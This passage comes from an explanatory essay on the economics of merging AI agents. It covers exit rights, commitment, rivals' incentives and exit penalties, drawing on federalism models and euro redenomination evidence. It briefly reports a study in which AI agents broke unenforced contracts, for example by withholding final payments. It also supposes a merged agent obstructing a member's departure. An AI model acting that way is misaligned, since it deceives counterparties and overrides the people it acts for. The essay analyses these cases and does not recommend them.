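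Some of that gain arises because members integrate further when they expect the union to last. Bordignon and Brusco describe the absence of rules for leaving as a commitment device, since it makes leaving harder. Renegotiation does not remove the trade-off if payments between members are costly. If members are also unsure of each other's situation, the federation is harder to hold together and a war over secession may break out.

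### How a right to leave can bind the stronger side

In the work discussed so far, a right to leave has mostly weakened the union. Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, reached the opposite result by adding a way to decide who gets what, which Chen and Ordeshook had left out.

In their model, two sides produce π₁ and π₂ in each period when separate, and K(π₁ + π₂) when together, where K is greater than 1. In each period one side sets the terms by proposing how to divide the product. This is the first side with probability p, which is at least one half, and the second with probability 1 − p, so p measures how far the first side dominates. In a merger, setting the terms might mean instructing the merged agent how to divide the year's earnings.

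The other side can accept the proposal or reject it. If it rejects, the result is deadlock, in which each side gets only what it produces alone, minus a cost c. If the union includes a right to leave, the side receiving the proposal can also secede. Both sides then pay a one-time dissolution cost s and produce alone from then on. Leventoglu and colleagues focus on the case where s is smaller than c. The union forms only if both sides agree to it beforehand; otherwise they stay independent.

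Without a right to leave, the side setting the terms has to offer the other only slightly more than deadlock would give it, and in the equilibrium it offers exactly π − c and keeps the rest. Let D be the total gain from avoiding deadlock in one period, which is (K − 1)(π₁ + π₂) + 2c. The weaker side then expects, on average per period,

(1 − p)D + π₂ − c.

The weaker side does at least as well by joining as it would alone only if p ≤ 1 − c/D. Above that threshold it refuses to join, even though both sides would gain from, say, an equal split of the surplus. The stronger side can promise such a split, but the promise isn't credible, because once the weaker side has joined, the stronger side does better by offering π₂ − c.

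With a right to leave, the outcome depends on how dominant the stronger side is. If p is below 1 − (c − (1 − δ)s)/(δD), nothing changes. The weaker side expects to set the terms often enough that it would rather take a bad offer today than lose the union, so its partner can disregard the right. Above that level the threat to leave becomes credible, and the stronger side has to raise its offer to

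x = [π₂ − (1 − δ)s − δ(1 − p)(D + π₂ − c)] / [1 − δ(1 − p)].

This offer leaves the weaker side exactly as well off staying as leaving. The weaker side accepts, and nobody secedes. A weaker side that foresees this joins as long as p is below (D − c)/(D − c + s), a higher threshold than it would have without a right to leave.

For example, suppose each side produces 1 alone, with K = 1.5, c = 0.6, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.9. Together they produce 3, and D is 2.2.

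| | No right to leave | Right to leave, s = 0.1 | Right to leave, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's offer when it sets the terms | 0.400 | 0.831 | 0.820 |
| Weaker side's average per period | 0.620 | 1.008 | 0.998 |
| Stronger side's average per period | 2.380 | 1.992 | 2.002 |
| Weaker side joins if p is below | 0.727 | 0.941 | 0.889 |
| Result at p = 0.9 | refuses | joins | refuses |

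The weaker side compares its average with the 1 it would get alone. In the middle column, the stronger side sometimes offers 0.831. If the weaker side accepts, it gets 0.831 now and can expect 1.008 a period afterwards, worth 9.9 in total. If it leaves, it gets 1 − 0.1 now and 1 a period afterwards, which is also worth 9.9. If it were offered 0.4, it would leave.

The stronger side gains most from granting the weaker side a right to leave. It gets almost 2 per period, compared with 1 if there is no such right and therefore no union. The right mainly restricts the stronger side, since the weaker side never uses it in equilibrium. A merger with a right to leave can therefore be the better commitment if the members would otherwise doubt that the agreed division will last.

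But the right to leave gives the weaker side little protection. Of the surplus of 1 that the union creates in each period, the weaker side gets 0.008, and it would get only about 0.018 even if it could leave without any loss. The stronger side can't make its partner worse off than it would be alone, but it keeps nearly all of the surplus. With s = 0.1, the right to leave changes the terms only if the stronger side sets them more than about 70% of the time. If K rises from 1.5 to 2, that threshold rises to about 80%, because a more productive union is harder to give up.

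A higher cost of leaving weakens the protection that being able to leave provides, whereas in the stay-or-leave condition it helps by deterring a member from taking a private gain and going. In the example, raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the weaker side refuse. Even a penalty equal to the harm that leaving causes would add to s and so remove some of the protection.

Leventoglu and colleagues do not consider payment in advance, which could replace the right to leave in this example. Without that right, the weaker side loses 0.38 a period by joining, which is worth 3.8 today. The stronger side gains 1.38 a period, worth 13.8 today, so it could pay the weaker side 4 at the start and both would be better off. This requires the stronger side to have the money and the weaker side to keep it where the union can't reach it. The second condition is hard to meet when a merger is meant to pool everything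 the members own.

The model also leaves out surprise departures, investments that depend on the union lasting, and any gain from looking permanent. Both sides know everything, so neither can bluff. They also can't respond to each other's past behavior, so neither can punish the other for an earlier unfair offer. Leventoglu and colleagues defend this restriction partly by arguing that regional governments change, which makes long-running retaliation less credible. AI systems that keep records and act for the same firms for decades might keep each other fair without a right to leave. The result shows that a right to leave can be worth having when the stronger side would otherwise rewrite the terms, but not that its benefits generally outweigh its drawbacks.

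### Evidence from unions of states

Some constitutional history fits the model. Leventoglu and colleagues point to Burma, where Burmans made up about two thirds of the population. The hill peoples' representatives agreed to a federal state on the condition that they could secede, and the constitution that took effect in 1948 included that right. The Amhara had long dominated Ethiopia. After the civil war there ended in 1991, minority groups insisted on a right to secede, and the new constitution granted it.

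The European Union offers a closer test, because its members joined voluntarily. Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, argues that a veto and a right to leave are substitutes, since either protects a member from unwanted changes, but that established members would rather grant the right to leave. This is because a veto blocks every change a member dislikes, while a member's threat to leave is credible only when it no longer benefits from the union. The convention that drafted a constitution for the union in 2002 and 2003 proposed a right to withdraw, which later became Article 50. By then the union had moved away from unanimous decisions, and ten countries, most of them much poorer than the existing members, were due to join in 2004. Huysmans coded the positions of 94 delegates to the convention and found that those from countries with unusual preferences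 were more likely to support the right to withdraw.

This is good evidence about who wanted the right to leave, but weaker evidence that the union could not have grown without it, because the ten countries joined in 2004 and Article 50 took effect only in 2009.

In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans looked for the same pattern in international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. Exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted voting than where every member had to agree. This fits the idea that weak states ask for the right to leave when they have no veto, although voting rules and exit clauses may both reflect other features of an organisation. Daßler and colleagues warn that an exit clause may have an effect even if no member leaves, since the stronger members may be restraining themselves to prevent departures.

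Federations rarely allow secession, whereas one survey found exit clauses in 60% of 142 randomly sampled treaties. Leventoglu and colleagues suggest that some federations never form because their weaker members would not trust a right to leave, so the federations that exist are those that could form without one. Many others grew out of conquest, without the weaker members' consent. The history of federations is therefore a poor guide to which terms would suit AI agents that merge voluntarily.

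### What does not carry over to AI agents

The model assumes that one side or the other sets new terms in each period. If the merged agent reliably gave fixed weights to its members' goals, there would be no new terms to set. A right to leave would then protect nobody from exploitation, though it might still let a member escape a deal it had misjudged, and its costs would remain. The protective argument applies when someone can change the merged agent's goals after the merger, for instance because one member runs the hardware or directs the retraining. This seems the more likely case with present methods for building AI systems.

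In the model, the weaker side can also refuse to cooperate. A province's own officials can obstruct federal policy, which keeps its worst payoff at 0.4 in the example. A firm that has handed its ships and its delegate to a merged agent may have nothing left to withhold. If refusing left both sides with nothing (c = 1), the weaker side would expect only 0.3 a period without a right to leave. With that right and s = 0.1, it would still get about 1.01. So an exit right matters more to a member that has given up every other way to resist, provided it can use that right.

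The protection from being able to leave also depends on what a side can produce alone afterward. Leventoglu and colleagues assume that a departing side produces as much alone as it did before. But a firm that shut down its delegate years ago, and whose staff have forgotten how to schedule ships, might produce only 0.8. In the example with s = 0.1, a weaker side that anticipated this would expect about 0.81 a period from the union and would refuse to join.

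The hardest assumption to carry over to a merger of AI agents is that the stronger side lets the weaker side go. Leventoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the other members may block or penalise a departure, and that ties may grow so deep that leaving becomes too damaging. Huysmans notes that the Soviet constitution contained a right to secede while the authorities sent advocates of independence to labour camps or psychiatric clinics. Huysmans also doubts that Ethiopia's right to secede exists in practice.

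In the example, the stronger side has good reason to grant the right to leave when the two sides merge, since it gets 1.99 a period with the union and 1 without. But once the weaker side has joined, the stronger side would get 2.38 if the right disappeared. The merged agent controls the pooled resources, including whatever the weaker member would need to leave, so a partner able to change the agent's goals could probably also make it refuse to release them. Even without tampering, the agent might obstruct a departure that would lower the weighted total it maximises, unless its builders made it value honouring the right. For the right to restrain the stronger side, the weaker member would have to keep the means of leaving somewhere that neither its partner nor the merged agent controls. It could start by keeping an intact copy of its old delegate on hardware it still owns.

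## Why rivals discount a merger that can be undone

A member that keeps a working copy of its old delegate is better protected from its partner, but a rival that learns of the copy also learns that the merger could end. The rival has no say in the merger's terms and can only estimate how likely the merged agent is to still exist, with the same members and goals, when a promise falls due or the time comes to carry out a threat. The more easily members can leave, the lower that estimate will be.

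### What a doubted promise or threat is worth

Suppose a fuel supplier could build a storage tank to serve the merged shipping company and port. The tank costs 7, and the merged agent offers to pay 1 a year for ten years. If the supplier sees a 5% chance each year that the merger will break up and end the contract, it expects about 7.6 in total (ignoring discounting) and builds the tank. At 10% a year it expects about 5.9, and it builds only if the annual payment rises to about 1.19. The merged agent then pays 19% more for as long as the merger lasts, even if no member ever considers leaving.

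Doubt affects threats more abruptly. Suppose a competing port is considering a price cut, and the merged agent threatens to match it. Suppose also that the competitor gains 4 if the merged agent doesn't match the cut and loses 2 if it does. The competitor will then cut its prices unless it thinks the chance of a match is above two thirds. If its estimate falls from 70% to 60%, a threat that would have fully deterred it no longer has any effect.

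Unlike the supplier, the competitor hopes the merger will end, and it may be able to help that along.

### Buying off the cheapest member

Suppose a rail operator has joined the merger too. If it left, the shipping company would lose 8 a year, the port operator 6 and the rail operator 1. The competing port would gain 3 a year if the merged network lost its rail link, so it offers the rail operator 2 a year to leave, which makes each of them better off by 1 a year. The offer works even though the average member would lose 5 by leaving, more than the competitor would pay, because the competitor needs only one member to leave.

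A merger is safe from a rival's offers to its members only if every member would lose more by leaving than the rival would gain from that member's departure. The weak point is therefore a member that is both loosely attached and hard to replace, which may not be the least attached member. For example, a rival would gain nothing from a rail operator's exit if another rail company could take over the next day, however loosely attached the operator was.

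The other members can also bid. If losing the rail link would cost them a total of 5 a year, they can outbid a competitor that gains only 3. The rail operator already gets 1 from staying, so a little over 2 a year from its partners is enough to keep it. Nobody leaves and the competitor pays nothing, but its offer has still moved 2 a year to the least committed member. The rail operator could therefore also gain by inventing such an offer, as the shipping company did when it bluffed about another port.

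Counter-bidding fails when a rival would gain more from breaking up the merger than all the members together would lose. If a merger earns its members 5 a year by costing a competitor 8, the competitor can afford to break it up. A merger can usually afford to keep its members if it makes them more productive, but it may not if it profits mainly at someone else's expense.

Members are also easiest to lure away during a price war, when the merger needs them most. Suppose each member gets 3 in a normal year, 0 during a price war and 1 a year if it leaves, and the merger returns to normal after the war. With a discount factor of 0.9, a member will stay if it expects the war to last ten years, but not eleven. With a discount factor of 0.7, the limit is three years. If the competitor also pays a leaver 1 a year for as long as the war would have lasted, the limit at 0.9 falls from ten years to six.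 Members may therefore leave early if the competitor looks able to sustain a long war, so it may never have to fight one.

### Commitment through an agent

Economists have studied a similar question about firms that hire managers. They start from Schelling's idea, summarised in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, that a player who has an agent play for it under irreversible instructions is committed to whatever those instructions require. A merged agent is such an agent, with several principals instead of one.

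Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed how owners can use this against competitors. In their model, two firms each have an owner, who cares only about profit, and a manager. The owners first choose how to reward their managers. Then the managers, who know each other's contracts, decide how much to produce. Each manager maximises

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

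where the owner chooses α. When α is below 1, the manager acts as though each unit cost less than it does, and produces more. The other manager knows this, expects a lower price and produces less.

For example, suppose the price is 20 minus the total output of firms A and B, and each unit costs 5 to make. The first, second and last rows of the table follow from Fershtman and Judd's formulas. The other two rows extend the example to an owner who might secretly change the contract.

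| Situation | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 5 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| A rewards sales (α = 0.25) and B knows it | 3.75 | 8.75 | 28.1 | 14.1 |
| B believes this, but A has secretly gone back to rewarding profit | 3.75 | 10.63 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| B thinks a secret change is as likely as not, but A has made none | 4.38 | 8.44 | 24.7 | 15.0 |
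| Both reward sales (α = 0.4) | 6 | 8 | 18 | 18 |

A's owner gains 3.1 by making the manager more aggressive, because B responds by cutting its output. But once B has done so, the owner would gain another 3.5 by quietly restoring the old contract, and B has good reason to suspect this. If B thinks a change is as likely as not, it cuts its output only half as much. A's aggressive manager still produces heavily, so A earns less than if it had not tried to commit.

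Fershtman and Judd defended their assumption that managers know each other's contracts by arguing that owners rarely change the contracts, that managers would learn them by competing repeatedly, and that each owner wants its own manager's incentives to be known. The last argument also applies to a merged agent, whose members would like rivals to know that it will fight. But a standing right to exit undermines the first argument, because any member can change the arrangement at any time.

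Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract hidden from outsiders can't commit anyone if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everybody knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between them. These conditions usually fail. When they do, terms that the parties adopt only to motivate the agent or to share risk can also bind the agent against outsiders.

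The same could happen in a merger. If the shipping company sold its scheduling system because running two was wasteful, a competitor can tell without reading the merger agreement that leaving would now hurt the company. The sale is credible because the company's reason for it had nothing to do with impressing competitors.

### When all the members want to change the terms

Even without an exit right, rivals would have another reason to doubt the merger. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considered an established firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a newcomer out of its market. The firm and the workers can't promise never to rewrite the contract when a change would benefit them both. Once the newcomer has entered, fighting it only costs them money, so they agree to stop. The newcomer foresees this and enters. Dewatripont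 found that the contract does not deter entry if the firm and the workers have the same information.

The port operator is satisfied if the shipping company can't change the merged agent's instructions alone, but a competing port isn't, because both members may want to change them in a price war. A permanent merger has the same weakness against outsiders as one its members can leave if they can jointly give the agent new orders, at least for threats that would hurt every member to carry out.

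Dewatripont found one way for such a contract to become credible again. If the firm or the workers know something that the other side doesn't, the firm may keep producing more than is profitable after the newcomer arrives, because the two sides can't agree on a reduction. For example, workers whose pay depends on demand they can't observe may refuse a cut in pay and output, in case the firm is exaggerating how weak demand is. This mistrust, ordinarily a disadvantage, protects the commitment. A merger of AI agents would tend to remove the mistrust, because the merged agent knows what both delegates knew and can show its members exactly how much they would save by giving in.

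A merger that can be undone still allows some commitment. *Commitment without Reputation* examines contracts that the parties are free to rewrite, in games where one side moves first. If outsiders can see the contract, the side that moves second gets the best outcome it can reach with a strategy that its own parties would not rewrite. So if a competitor cuts its prices first, the merged agent can still credibly threaten any response that its members wouldn't agree to abandon. The members might stick to matching the cut on routes where the merger still makes money, but probably not to an all-out price war.

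### A commitment that sometimes fails

A commitment can fail occasionally and still work. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) shows how often it can fail, using a model in which a user chooses an AI that can only cooperate and sends it to deal with somebody who has promised nothing. This is not a merger, because only one side gives anything up, but a merged agent is in much the same position when it makes a promise to an outsider.

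In the model, strangers meet once and play a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at its payoff plus b. With b = 3, it is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by defecting on a cooperator. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, cooperating yields 6x for one of them and defecting yields 5x + (1 − x), so without the AI they cooperate only if x is at least half.

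Now suppose one conditional cooperator adopts the restricted AI, and the stranger can see it. If the stranger is also a conditional cooperator, who would otherwise have defected out of caution, the two move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and the adopter gains 5. If the stranger is selfish, the adopter gets 0 instead of 1. Adopting pays when

5x > 1 − x

or when x is above 1/6. So some cooperation begins when a sixth of the population would return it, instead of half. Not every conditional cooperator adopts the AI, because each would rather meet somebody else who has taken the risk. When x is 0.4, 70% of them adopt it.

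Ao and Wu then weaken the commitment in two ways. First, they let the stranger notice the AI only with probability ρ, which raises the cutoff to 1/(6ρ), or about 0.21 at 80% visibility and 0.33 at 50%. They prove this result for ρ down to one third. As ρ falls towards that limit, the cutoff approaches one half, and the AI no longer extends cooperation to populations that could not have cooperated without it.

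An unreliable lock has the opposite effect. Suppose that with probability ε the restriction fails and the user can choose freely, and that strangers know ε but not whether the lock has failed this time. With these payoffs the cutoff becomes (1 − ε)/(6 − 2ε), which is slightly below 1/6: about 0.155 at a 10% failure rate and 0.143 at 20%. Conditional cooperators still cooperate at these rates, because they need only a 50% chance that the adopter will cooperate and have at least 80%. When the lock fails, the adopter defects, which raises its payoff by 1 against a selfish stranger and lowers it by 1 against a conditional cooperator. Near the cutoff, selfish strangers outnumber conditional cooperators by about five to one, so defecting helps the adopter on average.

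With these payoffs, this result holds only while ε is below one third. Above that, selfish users may gain by adopting the AI, collecting the cooperation it attracts and defecting whenever the lock fails. When ε is 1, the AI restricts nothing and so provides no commitment.

The comparison with exit rights depends on when the failures happen. In Ao and Wu's model, the lock fails at random, regardless of how much the user would gain by defecting, whereas a member with a standing exit right can choose when to leave. If a merger breaks up for unrelated reasons one year in ten, outsiders can treat it like a lock with a known 10% failure rate and go on dealing with it. If it would break up whenever a competitor forced it to fight, then for that competitor ε is 1, even if the merger has lasted thirty years without a fight.

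Being the only side to commit also has a disadvantage. When x is 0.4, conditional cooperators earn an average material payoff of 1.31 and selfish people earn 2.12, whereas everyone would earn 1 without the AI. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff spreads. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer until they make up only a sixth of the population, at which point nobody wants the AI any more.

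Letting people refuse to deal can prevent this. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone uses the restricted AI, turns away anyone who doesn't, and earns 3, although equilibria that favour selfish people remain. Similarly, a merged agent that always keeps its word to outsiders will attract those who want to exploit it, unless it can refuse to deal with them.

### How investors priced an exit from the euro

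The euro offers some evidence of how outsiders act when they doubt a union's claim to be permanent. The European treaties let a country leave the European Union but provide no way to give up the euro and remain a member. In 2012, investors still feared that some countries would abandon the euro and repay their debts in a new, weaker currency. Economists call this *redenomination risk*.

On 26 July 2012, European Central Bank president Mario Draghi said that "we think the euro is irreversible" (Draghi 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*). He added that this was no longer an empty word because governments had begun to act, and that the bank would do whatever it took, within its mandate, to preserve the currency. He also acknowledged that the extra interest some governments paid increasingly had to do with convertibility risk, the risk that a country would change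 its currency.

De Santis (2015), in *A measure of redenomination risk*, tried to separate that risk from others. He used credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a government's default and are sold in dollars or euros. The gap between the two prices reflects how far investors expect the euro to fall if the insurance pays out. De Santis compared this gap for Italy, Spain and France with the gap for Germany. Unexpected rises in this measure significantly widened the difference between governments' borrowing costs, most of all for Italy and Spain. Rises in one country also spread to others, which he took as a sign that the risk concerned the whole euro area.

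*The term structure of redenomination risk* measures the risk of a euro break-up by comparing government bonds that a country could convert into a new currency with bonds that it could not. At the height of the euro crisis, investors wanted nearly 7 percentage points more interest in the first year on convertible Italian bonds. They accepted up to 2 points less on German ones, since a new German currency would probably have gained value. The European Central Bank's interventions reduced the risk of a break-up for Italy but increased it for France and Germany. One possible reason is that supporting the weaker members made staying more expensive for the stronger ones. If so, making one member of a merger less likely to leave may make another more likely to.

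Later figures are smaller. Kremens (2024), in *Currency Redenomination Risk*, objects that De Santis's measure doesn't separate the risk of an exit from the risk of a default. He instead compares two kinds of default insurance on the same government, only one of which pays out if the country changes its currency, and corrects for other differences between them.

| | France, before the 2017 election | Italy, new government in 2018 |
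|---|---|---|
| Extra interest due to exit risk | 0.26 percentage points | 0.85 percentage points |
| Share of the total credit spread | 40% | about 30% |
| Implied probability of exit | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Implied fall in the new currency | 18% | 29.7% |

The probabilities are calculated as if investors were indifferent to risk, so they probably overstate the true odds if investors feared an exit. Kremens's method also misses exits that follow a default, which were a large part of the worry in 2012. Even so, he estimates that doubts about Italy's commitment cost its taxpayers €7.7 billion in extra interest, though Italy never left. The fuel supplier's 19% is an example of the same effect on a smaller scale.

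Investors also distinguished between members. When Italian exit looked more likely, borrowing costs elsewhere in the euro area did not move with it, so investors seem to have expected Italy to leave alone. When French exit looked more likely, borrowing costs rose in Portugal, Italy and Ireland and fell in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, as they would if investors expected the whole currency to break up. On these figures, Italy was more likely to leave, but a French exit would have ended the union. A rival deciding which member of a merger to detach would likewise have to weigh how likely each member is to leave against whether its departure would end the merger.

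Expecting a break-up can also help cause one. After Czechoslovakia split, the two new countries planned to keep sharing a currency for a time. Kremens recounts that depositors expected the Slovak currency to lose value, so they moved their money to Czech banks. Slovak banks ran short of capital, and the shared crown ended in February 1993. The new Slovak crown fell by about 10% against the Czech crown that year.

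The euro is only a partial guide to how rivals of merged AI agents would behave. Bondholders lend to governments and mostly want to be repaid, so their behaviour shows how outsiders price the chance that a member will leave, but not whether a competitor would spend resources to make one leave.

### When weaker commitment is better for everyone else

Rivals discount harmful commitments as well as useful ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has, and then neither can back down.

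If the successors were merged agents whose members could still leave, one or both demands might lapse before the conflict starts. Suppose each independently has a 30% chance of lapsing; the chance that both remain is then 49% instead of 100%. But an agent that can back out may find it safer to make greedy demands, so there could be more of them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI may refuse to include a clause letting it revoke its demand if the other AI has made an incompatible one, because an opponent that knew about the clause could exploit it by demanding more. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes a related tactic. An agent might stop itself from learning what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing early, but this is dangerous if both agents do it.

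The centre favours a different remedy, the *safe Pareto improvement*, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would but agree beforehand to make any conflict less destructive. For example, two agents could keep their original demands and add that, if these prove incompatible, each will propose a less harmful way to fight and accept it if the proposals match. Unlike a right to leave, this doesn't require either side to weaken its demands, but both must take part.

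Weaker commitment can help or hurt outsiders, depending on what the commitment is for. In the Fershtman and Judd example, when both owners use contracts that push their managers towards sales, the price falls from 10 to 8 and each firm's profit from 25 to 18, so customers would lose if the contracts stopped being credible. When firms compete by setting prices instead, the owners want their managers to keep prices high, which encourages the competitor to do the same, so customers would benefit if the arrangement ended. A competing port would have no reason to pay anyone to leave a merger that kept prices high in this way.

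A right to leave may also weaken a merged agent less as a trading partner than as a threat. The fuel supplier can ask the shipping company and the port operator to guarantee its contract separately, so that the contract survives a break-up, and both have reason to agree because the guarantees lower the price of fuel. But the competing port will never ask for a guarantee that the merged agent would go through with a price war.

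## Exit penalties and bonds

The competing port could tempt the rail operator out of the merger because leaving cost the operator only 1 a year and was worth 3 a year to the competitor. If leaving cost the operator more than an additional 2 a year, the competitor could not profitably offer enough to tempt it. An *exit penalty*, a sum that a member must pay or forfeit on leaving, adds such a cost. For a member with a discount factor of 0.9, a single payment of 20 is equivalent to losing 2 a year forever. Members keep the right to leave, so the penalty works only if it is high enough and somebody can collect it.

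### The smallest penalty that keeps a member in

Suppose the shipping company leaves by surprise, with the same payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), but now also pays a penalty F. It does at least as well by staying when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T − F + δP/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

F ≥ (T − R) − δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

The first term is the gain in the year of leaving, and the second is the present value of what the leaver loses afterwards. The penalty only has to cover the difference. At δ = 0.3 the difference is 2 − 0.86, or about 1.14. At δ = 0.5 it falls to zero, because a member this patient stays without a penalty.

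Patience has the opposite effect on a member that has a better option than the merger. Suppose the shipping company would earn 4 a year on its own after the first year, instead of 1. The second term then changes sign, because every later year outside adds to the gain from leaving.

| Discount factor δ | Smallest penalty if the leaver later earns 1 a year | Smallest penalty if the leaver later earns 4 a year |
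|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 11 |

A penalty that deters members with poor alternatives from leaving can be far too small for a member whose alternatives improve. Members that set the penalty when they merge have to guess how good those alternatives might become.

The formula also assumes that the leaver pays at once and with certainty. If the shipping company pays a year after leaving, with a δ of 0.3, the penalty has to be 3.81 instead of 1.14. If it thinks there is only an even chance of having to pay, the penalty has to double to 2.29. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a model of legal penalties, repeats a warning from the law-and-economics literature that raising a penalty to make up for uncertain enforcement works only if the chance of punishment doesn't depend on the circumstances. But a member that chooses when to leave will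 choose a moment when its partner is least able to collect.

### A promise to pay and a bond

A promise by the shipping company to pay 1.14 if it leaves works only if a court or some other authority can enforce it. Otherwise the company, having already broken its promise to keep its ships in the merger, does better by refusing to pay. A *bond* avoids this problem because the member hands over the assets in advance and loses them if it leaves, so no one has to collect payment afterward.

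*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) found that AI agents often break contracts that nobody enforces. The agents bought or supplied catering over eleven weeks of alternating payment and production. Each faced a programmed partner that kept to the contract until the agent broke it. As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol agents broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once they had all the food. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 agents did so in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol agents in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash agents in 16%. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not help.

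One Opus 5 supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped, reasoning that forfeiting the payments was cheaper than performing. The payments had worked like a bond until they became too small. Instructions not to defect, or a reminder that the parties would deal again, cut the defection rate to between 3% and 13% across the tests. A merger partner can't rely on this large reduction, because the principal writes the agent's instructions and profits when the agent breaks the contract.

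A bond deters a member from leaving only to the extent that the member still expects to get value from it. If the merger never ends and the holder never returns the bond or pays any income on it, the member has lost the assets whether it stays or leaves, so the threat of forfeiture doesn't deter it. If the holder will return the bond in ten years, a member with an annual discount factor δ of 0.9 values it today at only 35% of its face value. If the holder instead passes on income of about 11% a year, the same member values the bond in full.

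*Tempting the Agent* (2026) models markets in which AI agents post stakes. In the model, a larger stake increases the temptation to cheat if the staked assets could earn enough elsewhere, but it never enlarges the set of situations in which agents actually cheat. Staking an asset that pays income while locked costs less than staking cash that its owner could otherwise lend out.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI agents could deposit computing time, stake their public audit record, or leave their earnings with a third party until someone has verified the work. Computing time suits a merger better than reputation does, because a delegate that damages its reputation can return under a new name. But computing time may lose value quickly as hardware improves, so members would need to top up the deposit.

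### Who holds it, who decides and who collects

If the port operator holds the shipping company's bond, it can keep the money on a pretext. If the merged agent holds it, a member able to retrain the agent could make it release the bond. An outside holder is safer, but it must be strong enough to resist the leaver and have no stake in the result. The competing port, for example, should not hold the rail operator's bond.

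Somebody must also decide when a member has forfeited its bond. Leaving is usually easier to establish than bad faith, so a bond that depends on departure alone gives the parties less to argue about. However, a partner can make staying so unpleasant that a member leaves, and the injured member then loses its bond. A court may also refuse to enforce the sum. American courts generally enforce agreed damages only if they are reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* traces an argument among economists about such limits back to the 1970s.

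In the basic example, a limit of this kind causes no problem. After a surprise departure, the port operator loses 3 in the first year and 2 in each later year, a present value of about 3.86 at δ = 0.3. The penalty that keeps the shipping company in is 1.14, well below that loss.

If partners collect the exit penalty, they may gain from driving a member out. If the shipping company left openly, the port operator would lose 2 a year, worth 2.86 today at δ = 0.3. With a penalty of 1.14 the port operator still wants its partner to stay, but with a penalty above 2.86 it would do better to make the partnership unbearable and collect the penalty. At δ = 0.9 the limit is 20, but it falls to 5 if the port operator could earn 2.5 a year alone. The penalty of 11 needed to keep a shipping company with a good alternative would then reward the port operator for driving it out.

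Members can remove this motive by sending the money elsewhere. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, splits a forfeited stake equally between a treasury and an insurance pool. But the partner left with a dredged channel and no ships may then get nothing, so it will be more cautious about dredging. One compromise would be to pay the remaining members no more than their loss and send any excess to someone with no influence over the merger.

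### Penalties equal to the harm

Huysmans and Crombez argued in 2020 that a union should prevent only those departures in which the remaining members lose more than the leaver gains. A penalty equal to the remaining members' loss, plus their costs of arranging the separation, makes the leaver take that loss into account.

In their model, each of two members gets a net benefit from the union, which may be higher or lower than expected. A member that leaves under the exit clause pays its partner the penalty, and each side also bears a one-off separation cost. Suppose the merger is worth 3 to the port operator over its remaining life, and separating costs each firm 0.5. The penalty for the shipping company should then be 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so leaving would cost it 4 in total, including its own separation cost.

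If the merger now loses the shipping company 2, the company stays, because leaving would lose it 4. Without a penalty it would have left. Staying is efficient because the two firms together gain 1 from the merger and would lose 1 by separating. If the company's loss from the merger grows to 6, it pays the penalty and leaves. The firms then lose 1 together instead of 3. The port operator receives 3.5 and loses 0.5, which leaves it with 3, the same as if the merger had continued.

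The right penalty depends on how much the merger is worth to the member left behind. If the merger were worth only 1 to the port operator, the penalty should be 1.5. If it were worth −2, the penalty should be −1.5, so the port operator should pay the shipping company 1.5 to leave. Huysmans and Crombez showed that when both members face penalties of this kind and neither can gain by breaking out by force, the union survives only when it is worth keeping and otherwise ends peacefully.

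This requires someone to know how much each member benefits, which the merged agent would be unusually well placed to estimate. But the shipping company pays the port operator more when the estimate of the port operator's loss is higher, so each has a reason to influence that estimate.

The penalty has an upper limit because a member can leave by force. In a federation this means a unilateral or violent secession, and in a merger it might mean seizing the ships or cutting the merged agent off from them. Suppose breaking out costs the shipping company 3 and harms the port operator by 5, and the merger is now worth −3.5 to the company. If leaving under the clause costs 4, the company will break out instead, and the two firms will lose 8 between them. If the clause caps the penalty at 2.5, leaving under it also costs 3. Huysmans and Crombez assume that a member prefers the lawful way when the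 costs are equal, so the company leaves under the clause and the firms lose only 1 between them. Staying would have been slightly better, at a joint loss of 0.5, but the cap avoids most of the damage. A fixed penalty can do the same when nobody can observe the partner's benefit, provided that the members know roughly what breaking out would cost.

No federation has tried this. Huysmans and Crombez counted 23 of 192 constitutions in force that mention the secession of territory, and six that recognise some right to it. None sets a penalty. Their cases concern other conditions on leaving:

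- Serbia and Montenegro formed a state union in 2003 that either could leave after three years. In 2006 Montenegro passed the 55% threshold required in its referendum and left peacefully. Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia, Macedonia and Kosovo had no such clause when they left Yugoslavia or Serbia, and violence followed in all but Macedonia.
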